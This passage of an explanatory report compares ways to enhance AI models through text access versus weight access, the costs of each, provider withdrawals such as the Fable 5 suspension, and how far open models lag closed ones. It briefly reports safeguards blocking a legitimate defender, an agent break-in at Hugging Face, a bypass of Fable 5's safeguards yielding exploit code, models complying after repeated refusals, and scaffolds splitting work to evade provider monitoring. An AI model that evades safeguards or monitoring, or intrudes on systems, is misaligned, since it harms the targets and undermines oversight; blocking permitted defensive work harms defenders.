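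Prompt optimisers are also getting better. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reports that an agent that plans its own search for prompts beat GEPA with the same number of calls to the model, for under $20 per run. A user who can train the model can also combine prompt optimisation with training. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates between the two. GEPA finds several good prompts, the model answers each problem under all of them, and reinforcement learning updates the weights from the combined answers.

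### Keeping the lessons as text

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Yuzheng Cai, Siqi Cai and colleagues, 2025) imitates GRPO more closely. The model writes five answers to a problem and a grader scores them, as in ordinary GRPO. The model then summarises each answer, compares the successes with the failures, and writes a lesson. The software adds the lesson to a list, or uses it to revise or delete an earlier one, and puts the list into every later prompt.

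The team, from the Chinese company Tencent, ran three rounds of this on 100 maths problems. All the models below could run code, and the scores are percentages averaged over 32 runs:

| Model and method | Cost of learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 29.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning (ReTool) | About $10,000 | 67.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking mode | None | 29.1 | 19.5 |
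| Qwen3-32B, with written lessons | About $4 | 33.5 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, with written lessons | About $18 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

At 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning added 37 points on AIME 2024 and the lessons added 4. The two methods were applied to different Qwen models, but both models started from almost the same score, so the lessons apparently reproduced only about an eighth of the gain. The Tencent team emphasises that DeepSeek with $18 worth of lessons beat Qwen models with $10,000 worth of training, but DeepSeek has 671 billion parameters and already beat the ReTool model before it had any lessons.

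The lessons contain useful information, since DeepSeek's scores fell slightly when it wrote the same number of tips without attempting any problems first. Lessons are also easy to swap between tasks. Training can damage other skills: after its maths training, the ReTool model scored 18.3% on a web-search test, compared with 31.9% for the original Qwen.

The comparison across models still matters to a user with a fixed budget, because prompting a much stronger model can beat training a weaker one, even though prompting adds little to the stronger model's ability.

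### Searching and learning on a single problem

Some users need one excellent solution to one problem, such as a faster program or a better mathematical bound. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for such solutions without changing the language model's weights. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs and prompts a language model to alter some of the better ones. An evaluator, which the user usually supplies, scores the results. This process needs only text access to the model.

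*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a method that trains the model while it searches for solutions. In each of 50 steps, the method picks eight earlier solutions, makes 64 attempts to improve each one, and updates an adapter on all 512 results. The team used the open model gpt-oss-120b on Tinker, for about $500 per problem.

Ordinary GRPO tries to raise the average score, but here only the best solution counts. TTT-Discover therefore uses the advantage

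Aᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / mean(exp(βr)) − 1

along with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Suppose four attempts score 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. GRPO would give the last two advantages of 0.76 and 1.02. With β = 10, the new formula gives 0.07 and 1.91, so nearly all the encouragement goes to the best attempt.

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps TTT-Discover's search but replaces the training with a written memory. The model regularly summarises which coding mistakes to avoid and which ideas have raised the score, and later prompts include the relevant notes.

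Researchers have tried all these methods on the same three mathematical problems. Erdős's minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no single difference between their members occurs too often. The other two concern a function's convolution with itself. In each case, a program can compute exactly how good a proposed solution is.

| Method | Model | Do the weights change? | Erdős (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) |
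|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, second version | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash | No | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| 25,600 independent attempts | gpt-oss-120b | No | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| TTT-Discover's search, no training | gpt-oss-120b | No | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| The same search with written memory | gpt-oss-120b | No | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

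TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve on two of the three problems, but this is weak evidence about the effect of training, because the two systems used different models and probably different budgets. On the Erdős problem, even the frozen gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve with 25,600 independent attempts. The design of the search matters too. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system with a frozen model, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

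With the model and the search held constant, training helped on all three problems, and written memory helped slightly more. Liu and colleagues report that the memory also used 83 to 85% less computation than training. However, they took the training scores from the original papers instead of running the training again. The best result of a search depends partly on luck, so such small leads might not survive a repeat. Still, the result suggests that good written memory can provide most of what training adds on these problems.

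The strongest case for training comes from a contest to write a fast program for graphics chips. On an H100 chip, TTT-Discover's best program took 1,161 microseconds, and the best human entry took 1,371. The best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model took 5,390. But independent attempts can't build on one another, so some of that difference comes from the search rather than the training. Liu and colleagues tested only mathematical problems, so nobody knows whether written memory would close the gap here as well.

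*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to suggest changes, while a much larger frozen model writes the solutions. *HarnessTTT* (2026) likewise trains a separate model to propose improvements and leaves the working model unchanged. In principle, a user would need weights only for the model that makes the suggestions and could use the other through an API.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

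If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing good answers more frequent, a user could find the same answers by sampling the original model more often. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.On maths, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when k was large. An invented example shows how this can happen. Say that attempts are independent, and that a base model solves the easier half of a test 30% of the time and the harder half 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero:

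| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 15.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They conclude that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, while distillation can add new ways of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments also suggest that base models can already reason in these ways, and sharpened sampling relies on the same idea.

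One problem with pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. This matters less for coding, where guessing rarely produces a working program.

Another objection is that the training may have been too short or the problems too hard. GRPO can't learn from problems that the model never solves, so a short run on hard problems mostly improves what the model can already do. With longer training, or with easier problems first, the model may learn skills that raise its success rate on a hard problem from almost nothing to 1%, and it can then start to learn from that problem too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with such a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

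Part of the dispute is about what "beyond" means. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a base model could write anything given unlimited attempts. In practice, users can only run so many. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Training that raises the rate to one in ten has, for practical purposes, added an ability.

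Even if Yue and colleagues are right, API customers can't always use their finding, because they usually get a model the provider has already trained by reinforcement learning rather than the base model, which gives a wider range of answers.

### When text access is enough

These comparisons suggest that methods without access to the weights work best when the model already succeeds sometimes and its answers can be checked. The mathematical searches meet both conditions, and in them a frozen model did as well as a trained one or slightly better.

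Best-of-n sampling needs a checker for every new question, whereas reinforcement learning needs one only during training, on problems with known answers. If a model makes ten attempts at a maths exam question without an answer key, one may be right, but the user may not know which. Training therefore has a major advantage on tasks where answers are hard to check. Majority voting can replace the checker only when the right answer is also the most common one.

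Like training, prompt optimisation with GEPA needs scores only while it is writing the prompt. Its gains on HotpotQA show that a user with text access can do without a checker afterwards if the model lacks only an instruction. On competition maths, where the models lacked skill, reinforcement learning improved Qwen3 8B more than twice as much as GEPA did, and it improved 32-billion-parameter models far more than written lessons did. Training can also sometimes bring out an ability that prompts miss, as it did with the password-locked models.

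A good checker can take a lot of work to build, whichever method uses it. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

### Paying once or at every use

Whether a training run is cheaper than sampling ten answers to every question depends on how many questions there are. Suppose, with invented prices, that one answer costs $0.02 and a training run costs $9,000. Suppose also that one answer from the trained model is as good as the best of ten from the original and costs the same $0.02. If F is the cost of training, c the cost of an answer and n the number of samples, training pays for itself after

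N = F / ((n − 1)c) = 9,000 / (9 × 0.02) = 50,000 questions

A customer with 1,000 questions should sample, and one with a million should train. The break-even point is higher if the trained model is not quite that good. With a perfect checker, as in the earlier best-of-n example, ten answers that are each right 20% of the time include at least one right answer 89% of the time. A trained model that is right 60% of the time needs three attempts to beat that, which bring its success rate to 94%. The saving per question then falls from $0.18 to $0.14, and the break-even point rises to about 64,000 questions.

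Hosting fees can matter more. If the provider charges $3 an hour to keep the trained model available, that is $2,160 in a 30-day month. At a saving of $0.18 per question, the customer needs 12,000 questions a month to cover the fee. With 20,000 questions a month, the customer saves $1,440 a month after the fee and recovers the $9,000 in a little over six months. A customer who switches to a newer model before then has to pay for training again.

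The Tencent team estimates that training the ReTool model cost about $10,000, after which it answered maths problems for $0.005 each. Preparing written lessons for DeepSeek cost $18, and answering with them cost $0.02 per problem. On cost alone, training breaks even after about 665,000 problems, although DeepSeek's answers were also more accurate. The $0.005 figure assumes that four rented chips, costing $2 an hour in total, handle 400 problems an hour. Below 100 problems an hour, the trained model costs more per problem than DeepSeek, so the training cost is never recovered.

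An optimised prompt falls between the two. The search costs perhaps $20, but every request then includes the longer prompt. At GPT-6 Astra's price, 1,000 extra input tokens cost one cent per request, or $10,000 over a million requests, before any discount for caching. The cost of training on a single discovery problem can't be spread over many requests. TTT-Discover costs another $500 for each new problem, so it is worth using only if it finds a better solution than a frozen model could for the same money.

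## What is lost when a provider withdraws access

A training run pays for itself only if the customer can use the trained model for long enough. A customer who has the weights can decide how long to use the model, but an API customer depends on the provider. The provider can retire the model, remove a feature, ban a customer or a whole region, or suspend access for safety or legal reasons. It can also change how the model behaves without changing its name. The damage depends mostly on how much notice the customer gets and which parts of the enhancement they have copied.

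### Scheduled retirement

Most retirements happen because a provider has newer models to offer. The original GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI is removing it from the API 16 months later. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, such as those for coding or chat. Preview models can get much less, such as two weeks, although computer-use-preview got three months before it shut down in July 2026. If safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement, OpenAI promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

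When a provider shuts down a model, customers also lose the versions they tuned from it. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down customers' tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on 23 October. It recommended replacing them with ordinary models that lack the customer's training, such as GPT-5.5 in place of a tuned GPT-4.

In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who had tuned GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money was wasted. Another participant answered that the GPT-4.1 series had no shutdown date yet and that OpenAI would probably give six months' notice. GPT-4.1 mini had no shutdown date, but GPT-4.1 nano already did.

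Six months' notice can be too little time to recover the cost of training. The customer in the earlier example paid $9,000 to train a model and then saved $1,440 a month. If the provider announces the retirement on the day training ends, the customer saves $8,640 before the shutdown and is still $360 short.

The replacements OpenAI suggests don't always last long. It scheduled two old base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, for shutdown on 28 September 2026 and suggested GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini instead. GPT-5 mini is itself scheduled for shutdown 74 days later.

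Providers also remove features while the models stay available. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, and for reusable prompts, which customers stored on its servers. It told customers to move the prompts into their own software. Anyone whose only copy of an optimised prompt was on those servers had to save it before the shutdown.

### Bans on companies

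In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 capacity it sold to Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool. According to Windsurf's own account, Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf had less than a week's notice. Other companies that hosted Claude could supply some capacity, but not enough for all of Windsurf's users. Users on free and trial plans lost direct access, and paying users faced possible shortages. Windsurf lowered its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts.

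Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned limited computing resources. The takeover never went through, and by 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

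OpenAI announced a similar cutoff for Cursor on 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of the company. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days after the announcement and the longest notice the contract allowed, and refused to supply any new models in the meantime.

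Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own API keys. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), these keys would have worked for chat and agent requests but not for autocomplete, background agents or the command-line tool. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of the tool's model traffic. Cursor also had its own model, Composer, built on open weights that OpenAI could not withdraw.

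The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French press account. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers all the GPT-6 models. Cursor's users kept the older models throughout, but apparently waited about three months for GPT-6 Astra under Cursor's contract.

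The new agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), and OpenAI hasn't explained why it reversed its plan.

Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned companies is much broader. Its terms already barred customers in China and some other regions, but companies from those regions still got access through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region. The rule applies wherever the company operates, as RTÉ reports, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary would also lose access.

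Anthropic said it banned companies controlled by countries such as China partly because authoritarian governments could force them to share data, and partly because of the risk of distillation. The ban could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports a possible effect on Anthropic's revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

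### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, it received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

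Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the suspension removed little or no dangerous ability that people couldn't get elsewhere, though Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion.

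The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Customers had been without the model for 19 days. It had been available for only three days before that, so few of them can have built much on it, and the same order a year after release would have done far more damage.

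In a case similar to Fable 5's, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Changes under the same name

Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. An agent that had worked well with Fable 5 in early June could therefore get a weaker model at some steps in July, even though neither the agent nor the model's name had changed.

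Anthropic announced this change, but a provider could make a similar one without telling anyone. Customers can reduce the risk by requesting a dated model name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of one ending in "latest", which the provider can point at a newer version. A dated name doesn't protect them from changes to safety filters or other software around the model.

Customers can also watch for changes by running the same test regularly, but a small test won't reveal much. Suppose the company that sorts complaints had 90% accuracy last month and the model's true accuracy has since fallen to 85%. With 200 test complaints each time, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples is

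√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

A drop of 5 points is then only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 complaints, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the same drop is more than three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. Using the same complaints both times makes the test more sensitive.

### What the customer keeps

After a withdrawal, customers still have whatever they stored themselves, but some of it is useless without the model:

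| Enhancement | What remains | What the user needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, worked examples and written lessons | The text, if the user saved it | Another model and new tests |
| Agent software and retrieval | The program and the documents | Another model and changes to the interface |
| Voting and best-of-n | The sampling program and any checker | Another model |
| Methods that use probabilities | The program and any small local models | Another model that exposes the same numbers |
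| Distillation | The collected replies and the student's weights | Nothing further to run the student |
| Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model | The examples, prompts and graders | Another model to train, and the cost of training it |
| Adapter for an open model | The adapter, if the user downloaded it | A copy of the same open model |
| Merging, steering and the user's own training, with held weights | Everything | Hardware to run the model |

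Methods that use a model's output probabilities need access to the replacement model's probabilities, and they also need new settings. For example, the complaint company would have to recalibrate its confidence scores, because another model will be overconfident in different cases.

A developer distilling a model who has already collected the teacher's replies can finish ordinary fine-tuning or GAD without the teacher. On-policy distillation with the teacher's log-probabilities stops immediately, because it needs the teacher at every step.

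Hosted access to an open model is easier to replace than access to a closed one. When Goodfire deprecated Ember, its customers lost a convenient way to steer Llama 3.3 70B, but anyone with enough hardware could still run the model and make new steering vectors. Nobody can take away weights that a user already holds, but those weights can become outdated. Their developer may stop publishing newer versions, and the user may eventually want a stronger model. An adapter or steering vector made for the old model usually won't work on the new one.

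### Moving prompts and scaffolds

The share of a prompt's benefit that survives a move to a new model is the gain from the old prompt on that model divided by the gain from a prompt made for it. The GEPA prompts that Agrawal and colleagues moved from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 mini kept about 74% of the possible gain (9.0 of 12.2 points). The prompts in *Beyond the Answer* transferred badly, but that test was small, and two results are too few to predict how much another prompt would lose.

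A prompt usually mixes facts about the task with corrections for one model's habits, and the facts should transfer more easily to another model. The complaint company's rule that a late parcel counts as "delivery", even if the customer wants a refund, is useful with any model, while a rule against apologising before giving the category is useful only with a model that tends to apologise. Detailed procedures are riskier to reuse, since Land found that they made strong models worse at the hardest puzzles.

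A customer may be no worse off even if a prompt loses much of its effect on a new model. Suppose a prompt raised the old model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, and the new model scores 88% without it and 92% with it. The prompt now adds 4 points instead of 10, but the customer's accuracy has still risen from 90% to 92%. This will often happen when a customer replaces an old model with a newer one. It is less likely after a ban or a suspension, when the customer may have to move to a weaker model.

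The company can also optimise the prompt again, which takes little effort if it has kept its test complaints and scoring program. These may therefore be more worth keeping than the prompt itself.

Scaffolds are ordinary software, so most of their code will run with any model. Only the formats for tool calls and special features, such as replaying hidden reasoning, depend on the provider. ARC Prize's Standard harness avoids such features, but GPT-6 Astra scored much lower without them. Lencevicius's test on Gemini suggests that better notes might recover much of the difference.

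Using several providers helps only if no single model is essential. Land's system could lose Claude Opus 4.5 and still have candidates from two other models. Losing GPT-5.2 would be worse because it is also the judge, and Land would have to test whether another model could choose among the candidates equally well.

### Replacing a tuned model

A customer whose tuned model is about to disappear still has the training file. They can use it to train another model, but probably not at OpenAI, which is closing its fine-tuning service. Another provider might require a different format for the examples, and the old learning rate and number of epochs may not suit the new model.

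During the notice period, the customer can also use the old model's outputs to train a replacement. The complaint company could have the old model categorise 50,000 unlabelled complaints, then fine-tune an open model on the results, if the provider's terms allow this. The new model would copy some of the old one's mistakes, so staff should check a sample. Six months is plenty of time for this, but with less than a week's notice, rate limits could prevent it, and a suspension like Fable 5's leaves no time.

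After reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer keeps the prompts and usually the grader, and can repeat the training on an open model through a service such as Tinker. If the grader relied on another of the provider's models, the customer has to replace that model too.

### The case for and against revocable access

A provider that can revoke access can stop misuse and correct mistakes for all its customers at once. When Anthropic added the new classifier to Fable 5, every request went through it, including requests from people who would have preferred the old version. A developer that has published its weights can release a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. A provider can also cut off a single abusive account without interrupting anyone else's access.

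The same control means customers can lose access for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Windsurf's users lost Claude because of reports about who would buy the company, and Cursor's users faced a cutoff because of a dispute with Cursor's new owner. Fable 5's customers lost access because of a government order that Anthropic disagreed with. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. But it argued that recalling a widely used model over one narrow way around its safeguards would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard.

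Several of these disruptions were temporary, and the Cursor cutoff never happened. A company that builds a product on one model still has to prepare for permanent loss of access, because it can't know whether access will return. Keeping a second model tested and ready costs money even if the provider never withdraws the first.

A provider also has limited control over who uses its models. Approved resellers usually follow its decisions, but Windsurf got some Claude capacity from other hosts after Anthropic reduced the direct supply. According to RTÉ, some people in China reach American chatbots through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Five months after extending its ownership rule, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's tests of the Fable 5 exploit suggest that people who do lose access can often switch to a substitute.

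A provider has no technical control over outputs that a customer has already collected. If someone had trained a student model on Fable 5's answers in the three days after Fable 5's release, the student model would have kept working throughout the 19-day suspension.

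## How well restricted access limits who can enhance a model

The strongest models are closed, and people can enhance them only in the ways their providers allow. Anyone who wants to use every technique has to start with a weaker open model, which no provider can withdraw. The further open models lag behind closed ones, the more a provider limits enhancement by keeping its weights private.

### How far open models trail

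In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The top score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so a four-month lag is about 5 points.

Epoch AI also measured the gap in points directly and got 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month estimate implies a smaller gap, mainly because it uses a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of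 the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months, or 7 to 7.5 points, which is close to the direct measurement.

The gap may be even larger than 8 points. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower those models' scores.

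### Whether an enhancement can make up the difference

A user can't tell from a gap in index points whether an enhanced open model would beat a closed one, because the index averages over many tests, and an enhancement may add 50 points on one task and nothing on another. Converting a compute-equivalent gain into index points also requires knowing how many points a given increase in compute adds.

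The user can also enhance the closed model, at least through prompts and software. Let S be a model's score on the user's own task before any enhancement, and G the gain from every technique the user can apply to it. The open model is the better choice if

G_open − G_closed > S_closed − S_open

Suppose a closed model solves 80% of a company's tasks, an open one solves 70%, and agent software adds 6 points to either. Training then has to add more than 10 further points for the open model to beat the closed one. Reinforcement learning can add that much on some tasks but not others. It added 37 points to one Qwen model on competition maths but only 1 point to another on HotpotQA.

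Many users only need a model that is good enough. The analyst firm RedMonk suggests the closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard for "good enough" and thinks open models reached it between April and July 2026, according to the Japanese press article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* from @IT. RedMonk also cites an estimate that Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of companies' token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in early 2025 and 63% in July 2026. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this rise suggests that many companies already accept a weaker model, though some may do so only for the price.

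A closed model's higher benchmark score could also be of little use to someone who wants help with a crime, because the model may refuse the task or its provider may ban their account.

### Why the lag differs by field

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this type.

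CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, compares GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, describes another of its tests, which asks models about photos of furniture assembly. The most recent general comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

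| Test | Open models | Lag behind closed models | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | May 2026 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | July 2026 |
| Network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | July 2026 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Open models generally | About 7 months | September 2026 |
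| Cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Frontier scores (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 93 days; 177 days | December 2026 |

These tests use different tasks and methods, so the table can't show whether the lag is growing. AISI's figures suggest that the lag in cyber had been shrinking from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) forecasts that the lag will grow to as much as nine months because Chinese developers are losing access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models. Raschka's figure of 93 days for a Chinese model doesn't support that forecast so far.

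AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so an attacker who enhanced one might do better than these tests suggest. Low prices also make repeated attempts easier. At advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Claude run. However, DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, and extra runs help only if they don't all fail at the same step.

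### What a provider can control

Shevlane compares structured access with the way DNA synthesis labs screen each order, so that researchers get what they need without anyone getting the means to make a weapon.

A provider that runs the model itself can let a vetted hospital fine-tune it and refuse the same service to an anonymous account. It can also limit requests, watch for suspicious patterns, and change the rules when a use turns out to be harmful. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing the weights. Refusal training stays in the published model, but users can often reverse it. AISI didn't need to reverse this training in DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

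Restricted access is most effective against enhancements that change the model. Customers of closed models can't merge them, edit their activations or train them with their own reinforcement learning algorithm. Restricted access is less effective against scaffolds, which run on the customer's computer, although every call a scaffold makes to the model still goes through the provider's monitoring.

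Even if open models eventually catch up, the delay can be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that this time can be short for an individual flaw. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

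### Where control leaks

Davidson and colleagues warn that enhancements may be hard to govern because a wide range of people can afford to develop them. Land, for example, built his ARC-AGI-2 scaffold without needing any provider to approve the design. A scaffold can also split a project among several providers, so each may see only a few harmless-looking requests. With distillation, the provider doesn't even control the finished student model.

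Defenders of open release also question how much harm the restrictions prevent. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm open weights make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools such as a search engine. They found too little evidence to measure this risk for many kinds of misuse. They also say open models benefit competition, research and transparency, and give more people a say in how models behave.

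The marginal-risk argument is most convincing for models that are no better than existing open ones. Once a capable open model is available, publishing another like it adds little danger, and preventing customers from fine-tuning a similar closed model protects few people. But publishing a model well ahead of all the others would end the preparation time that AISI wants to preserve. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much defenders can do during the lag of four to seven months.

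### The costs of restriction

Restrictions can also block the people they are meant to protect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help with its defence, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. It used an open GLM model instead. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, replies that attackers such as ransomware groups can change their tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

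Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards can fail to distinguish defence from attack. Defenders don't necessarily need open weights, since a provider could give vetted security teams a less restricted version of its model. But a team responding to an attack may not have time to apply for access.

Restricting access to weights also hinders outside research. Some of the work by AISI's Model Transparency team requires weights, and a researcher who can't read a model's activations has to trust the developer's account of them. Companies have commercial reasons to object to restrictions. When the White House hinted in July 2026 that it might ban American firms from using Chinese models, NVIDIA's head published a letter against restricting open models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed it, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic, which argues that open models lack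 safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and biology, was not among the first signatories.

Another objection is that structured access lets a few companies decide who can use the technology and how. Shevlane accepts that this is a danger and proposes that governments or independent bodies set the rules. He also denies that publishing weights spreads power evenly, because people who download a model can use it freely but gain no say in how others use it. Those who gain most may be the already powerful, such as employers, who can use AI to monitor workers far more easily than workers can use it to monitor them.

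Rules on restricting access to models mostly don't exist yet, so a company that restricts access is for now mostly following its own judgement. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web.

### What a test through text access can miss

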